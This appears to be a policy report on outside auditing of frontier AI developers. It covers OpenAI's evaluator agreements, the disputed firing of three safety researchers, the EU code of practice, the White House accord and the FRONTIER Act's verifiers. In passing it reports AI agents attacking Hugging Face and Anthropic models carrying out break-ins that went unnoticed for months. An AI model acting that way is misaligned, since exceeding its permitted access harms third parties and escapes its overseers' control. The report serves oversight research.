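On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Critics say the November agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

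OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He welcomed the agreements but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the promise.

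The critics are right about the present terms, since an employee does not normally need approval to talk to each colleague. OpenAI's best defence is that this is a first phase. Readers will soon be able to check that, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo had also asked for more. In September it argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. Apollo then accepted a narrower arrangement, which is defensible because it will learn things it could not have learned from outside, and it secured the right to explain publicly what it could not assess.

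### Three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

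OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarised TechCrunch and CNBC reports. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

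Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter responds that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

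Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three also denied leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and if it could not rely on staff to protect its secrets, it would have a good reason to keep assessors out.

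The dismissals may make other employees less candid even if OpenAI was right on every point. An employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job, without learning exactly which rule he broke, has a reason to tell the next assessor as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are already afraid to speak. That is their impression, and nobody has published a survey that could test it.

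OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but METR and Apollo are not government agencies. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would burden OpenAI very little, and they would help most if they named some things that staff may always tell an assessor, such as that a manager ignored a warning.

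Apollo could help readers interpret any silence from staff by reporting how many employees it asked to interview, how many declined and how many approached it unprompted. If almost nobody outside the approved list came forward in four months, that would not be a sign that all was well.

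## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

METR and Apollo can look inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law could give assessors access that a company cannot withdraw after a damaging report, and could protect employees who talk to assessors. As of December 2026, the European Union's detailed rules for outside assessors are in a voluntary code, and the most ambitious American scheme is still a bill.

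### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. The European Commission expects the code's safety chapter to concern only a few companies.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the Act by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

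The code covers culture, which is unusual for a set of rules about AI. Companies that sign it promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives seven examples of signs of one. The right-hand column below lists evidence that an outsider could look for, and is not part of the code.

| Indicator in the code | What an outsider could check |
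|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework | Whether staff can describe the framework |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Written objections and what happened next |
| Incentives and independence discourage risk assessors from taking excessive risks | Who sets their pay and promotion |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Questions, response rate and results for each team |
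| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Number of reports and time taken to resolve them |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the messages |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risk | Their later pay, reviews and dismissals |

Most of these indicators concern what people do, so an assessor could check them without guessing at anyone's values. But they are only examples, so a company could send the yearly message about whistleblowing, never survey its staff, and still say it was promoting a healthy culture.

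The code also doesn't require an outsider to check any of this. Companies must provide external assurance about their risk management only "as appropriate". At least every 12 months, they assess for themselves whether they have followed their safety framework.

The code's rules for testing models are much stronger. A company must normally have independent evaluators test a model in addition to its own testing. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They should get enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

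Evaluators are also supposed to control publication of their findings. That would improve on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the text. However, existing confidentiality obligations still apply, so a company could regain much of that control through a broad nondisclosure agreement.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is sensible while there are few good evaluators, but a company that wanted to avoid them could offer terms that nobody would accept.

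The experts who led the drafting also worried about enforcement. They wanted the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission body that receives companies' reports, to grow to 100 staff.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

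The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports.

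Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord.

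An auditor who tests whether controls work will learn more than one who only confirms that they exist. But the accord is mostly about controls, and a company's worst problem may be how its managers treat a warning. Duball mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Such conflicts between speed and safety reveal a company's safety culture, but an auditor under the accord might never ask for those emails.

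The US government also tests some models. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such tests can show a model's capabilities, but not how its developer responds to a warning.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest American developers to undergo outside assessment. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

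The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of assessment. The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework. It would apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

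A developer with a weak framework could pass that audit easily. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, including for models that only the developer's own staff use. Covering these internal models would close a serious gap, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI never intended to release.

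The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that response was adequate.

A weakness of the bill is what it counts as good enough. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

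0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so on a simple reading the model passes, although many people would refuse to accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. If the true probability were 6%, the expected damage would be $60 billion and the model would fail. No verifier can currently tell 1% from 6% with any confidence, and the developer will have every reason to argue that the benefits are huge. Westover's objection to safety cases, that auditors lack a principled standard, applies here too.

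The consequences of a bad finding depend on the kind of failure. A developer that breaks its own framework or denies a verifier access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A verifier that thinks a framework is inadequate would recommend corrections, but under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must make them. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

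The Secretary could then suspend a model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. METR has no comparable power to act on its findings at Anthropic.

Developers would also have to report a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Anthropic did not notice its models' earliest break-in for many months, so this deadline would not have helped, but a verifier searching the company's records might have found the break-in sooner.

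### How much assurance an audit gives

Neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act has a simple way to tell the public how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to do this. The higher the level, the less auditors rely on what the company tells them. Audits at the lower levels support conclusions mainly about a particular AI system, while those at the higher levels examine the whole organisation.

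Level 1 represents the best auditing practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable AI. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. Level 2 auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was probably close to Level 1, because it concerned one model and used benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Apollo's review of training data, monitoring and internal use is closer to Level 2. Auditors cannot carry out Level 3 or 4 audits until more research is done.

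The scale would be useful because two reports can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. "We found no serious problems" is weak evidence of safety if the auditor only read a policy, and much stronger if the auditor chose which records to open. Putting the level on the cover would let readers distinguish between the two reports.

Auditors would examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. They would review governance records, interview staff, and compare their findings with the company's own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. For example, an auditor could pick three recent launches, check the records for who approved each one and when, and ask the people who had objected whether the written account was fair.

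Slow-changing matters such as governance and culture would get a thorough review periodically, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse if they changed. Letting findings lapse is a good rule for AI companies, where a team could launch an unmonitored agent days after an auditor confirmed that monitoring covered every internal agent.

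Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could hold poor auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. They compare it to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Who should choose the verifier?

Supporters of private verifiers base their argument on the speed of AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation favors the FRONTIER Act because it licenses specialists instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods while the government holds them accountable for results.

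Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their argument on the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. They say the public learned of the break-ins because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Hugging Face had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, but the argument is strong for Anthropic's incidents. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the bill's success.

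Freedman and Hadfield also point out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies generally choose and pay the auditor who decides.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, argues that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. The problem could be worse than in ordinary accounting because so few developers would meet the $5 billion threshold. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

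American hospitals already hire government-approved accreditors in nearly the same way, and the largest accreditor missed most serious deficiencies. Those misses are a good reason to doubt that a government licence guarantees careful work, though they may not have been caused by hospitals' power to choose their accreditor.

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. However, a harsh report may lose a verifier its client within months, while an overlooked danger may not cause an accident for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless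 their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is too optimistic. Insurers would have a better incentive than verifiers who are paid a fee, but the cap on the policy's payout would limit it. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it. Even if inspections could remove the whole risk, the insurer would lose money by spending more than $10 million a year on them.

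Insurers also need information to set a price. Freedman and Hadfield think insurance for these risks is difficult today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment. Insurance and verification might therefore work better together than alone.

A simpler reform would keep the verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system that assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked their readings. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a registration fee, so a second fee to pay for verifiers would be a modest change. Developers might object to sharing secrets with a verifier they had not chosen, but the government could require every licensed verifier to meet the same security standards.

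The bill also lets the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. This could do for AI what the re-surveys did for hospitals if a different verifier carried it out and nobody could predict which findings it would check, but the bill requires neither.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, holds that outside assessment complements companies' internal processes. This accurately describes the work, since a small visiting team cannot watch every training run or respond to alerts at all hours, but it does not settle who should prevail when the assessor and the company disagree.

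Some states are trying private verification first. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which would have offered stronger legal protection, failed in 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of the idea, with a report due by November 2026.

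The industry has also objected to mandatory audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described complaints about the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act.

### What each scheme guarantees

The table compares the schemes that involve an outside assessor. California's law is missing because it does not require one.

| | EU code: model evaluators | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
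|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Company, which must explain its choice | Company | Company | Company, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays? | Not specified, but evaluators cannot depend on the company financially | No rule reported | Company; pay cannot depend on the result | Company |
| What access is guaranteed? | Adequate access to the model, information and time | No rule reported | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The same, for ongoing assessment |
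| Can visits be unannounced? | No stated right | No rule reported | No stated right | No stated right; access must be "timely" |
| Can staff speak confidentially? | No stated right | No rule reported | No stated right | No stated right |
| Who controls publication? | Evaluator, within confidentiality obligations | No rule reported; board committee evaluates reports | Company, which must justify redactions | Company, but officials can challenge redactions and see the full report |
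| What follows a bad finding? | Company must reduce risks it judges unacceptable; Commission can order a recall | No penalty | Fines for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |

Surprise visits matter less at an AI company than at a hospital if the assessor can read old records, since nobody can alter last month's messages without leaving traces. "Timely" access could still mean a week's delay, long enough for managers to brief the staff an assessor has asked to see. Omitting private interviews matters more than omitting surprise visits, because records may not show that people are afraid.

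### Protecting people who speak to assessors

Whistleblower laws fill only part of this gap. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious AI risks when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The indicator on retaliation in Europe's code concerns information that reaches "competent authorities". The code's drafters thought existing European protections were too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for anonymous reports.

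These protections were not designed for conversations with non-profit assessors such as METR or Apollo, which are neither government authorities nor colleagues. An engineer who tells one of them that a manager disregarded a warning may therefore have no special protection. OpenAI's staff have good reason to want a clear rule, because the company dismissed METR's main contact there, for disputed reasons.

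The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, may offer whistleblowers less protection than the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft had a part headed "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections", but Trahan's office lists no section on whistleblowers in the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report serious incidents to the government in confidence. But a manager ignoring a warning is not in itself an incident. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. That list does not include whistleblowing, so California's whistleblower protections for employees would probably survive.

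Congress could fix much of this by adding a few sentences to the clause that gives verifiers access to staff. The new text could guarantee interviews without a manager or company lawyer present, and forbid retaliation for anything an employee tells a verifier in good faith. The bill currently lets a developer impose confidentiality rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a company insisted on a list of approved interviewees, as OpenAI has done with Apollo, a court might have to decide whether the list met that test.
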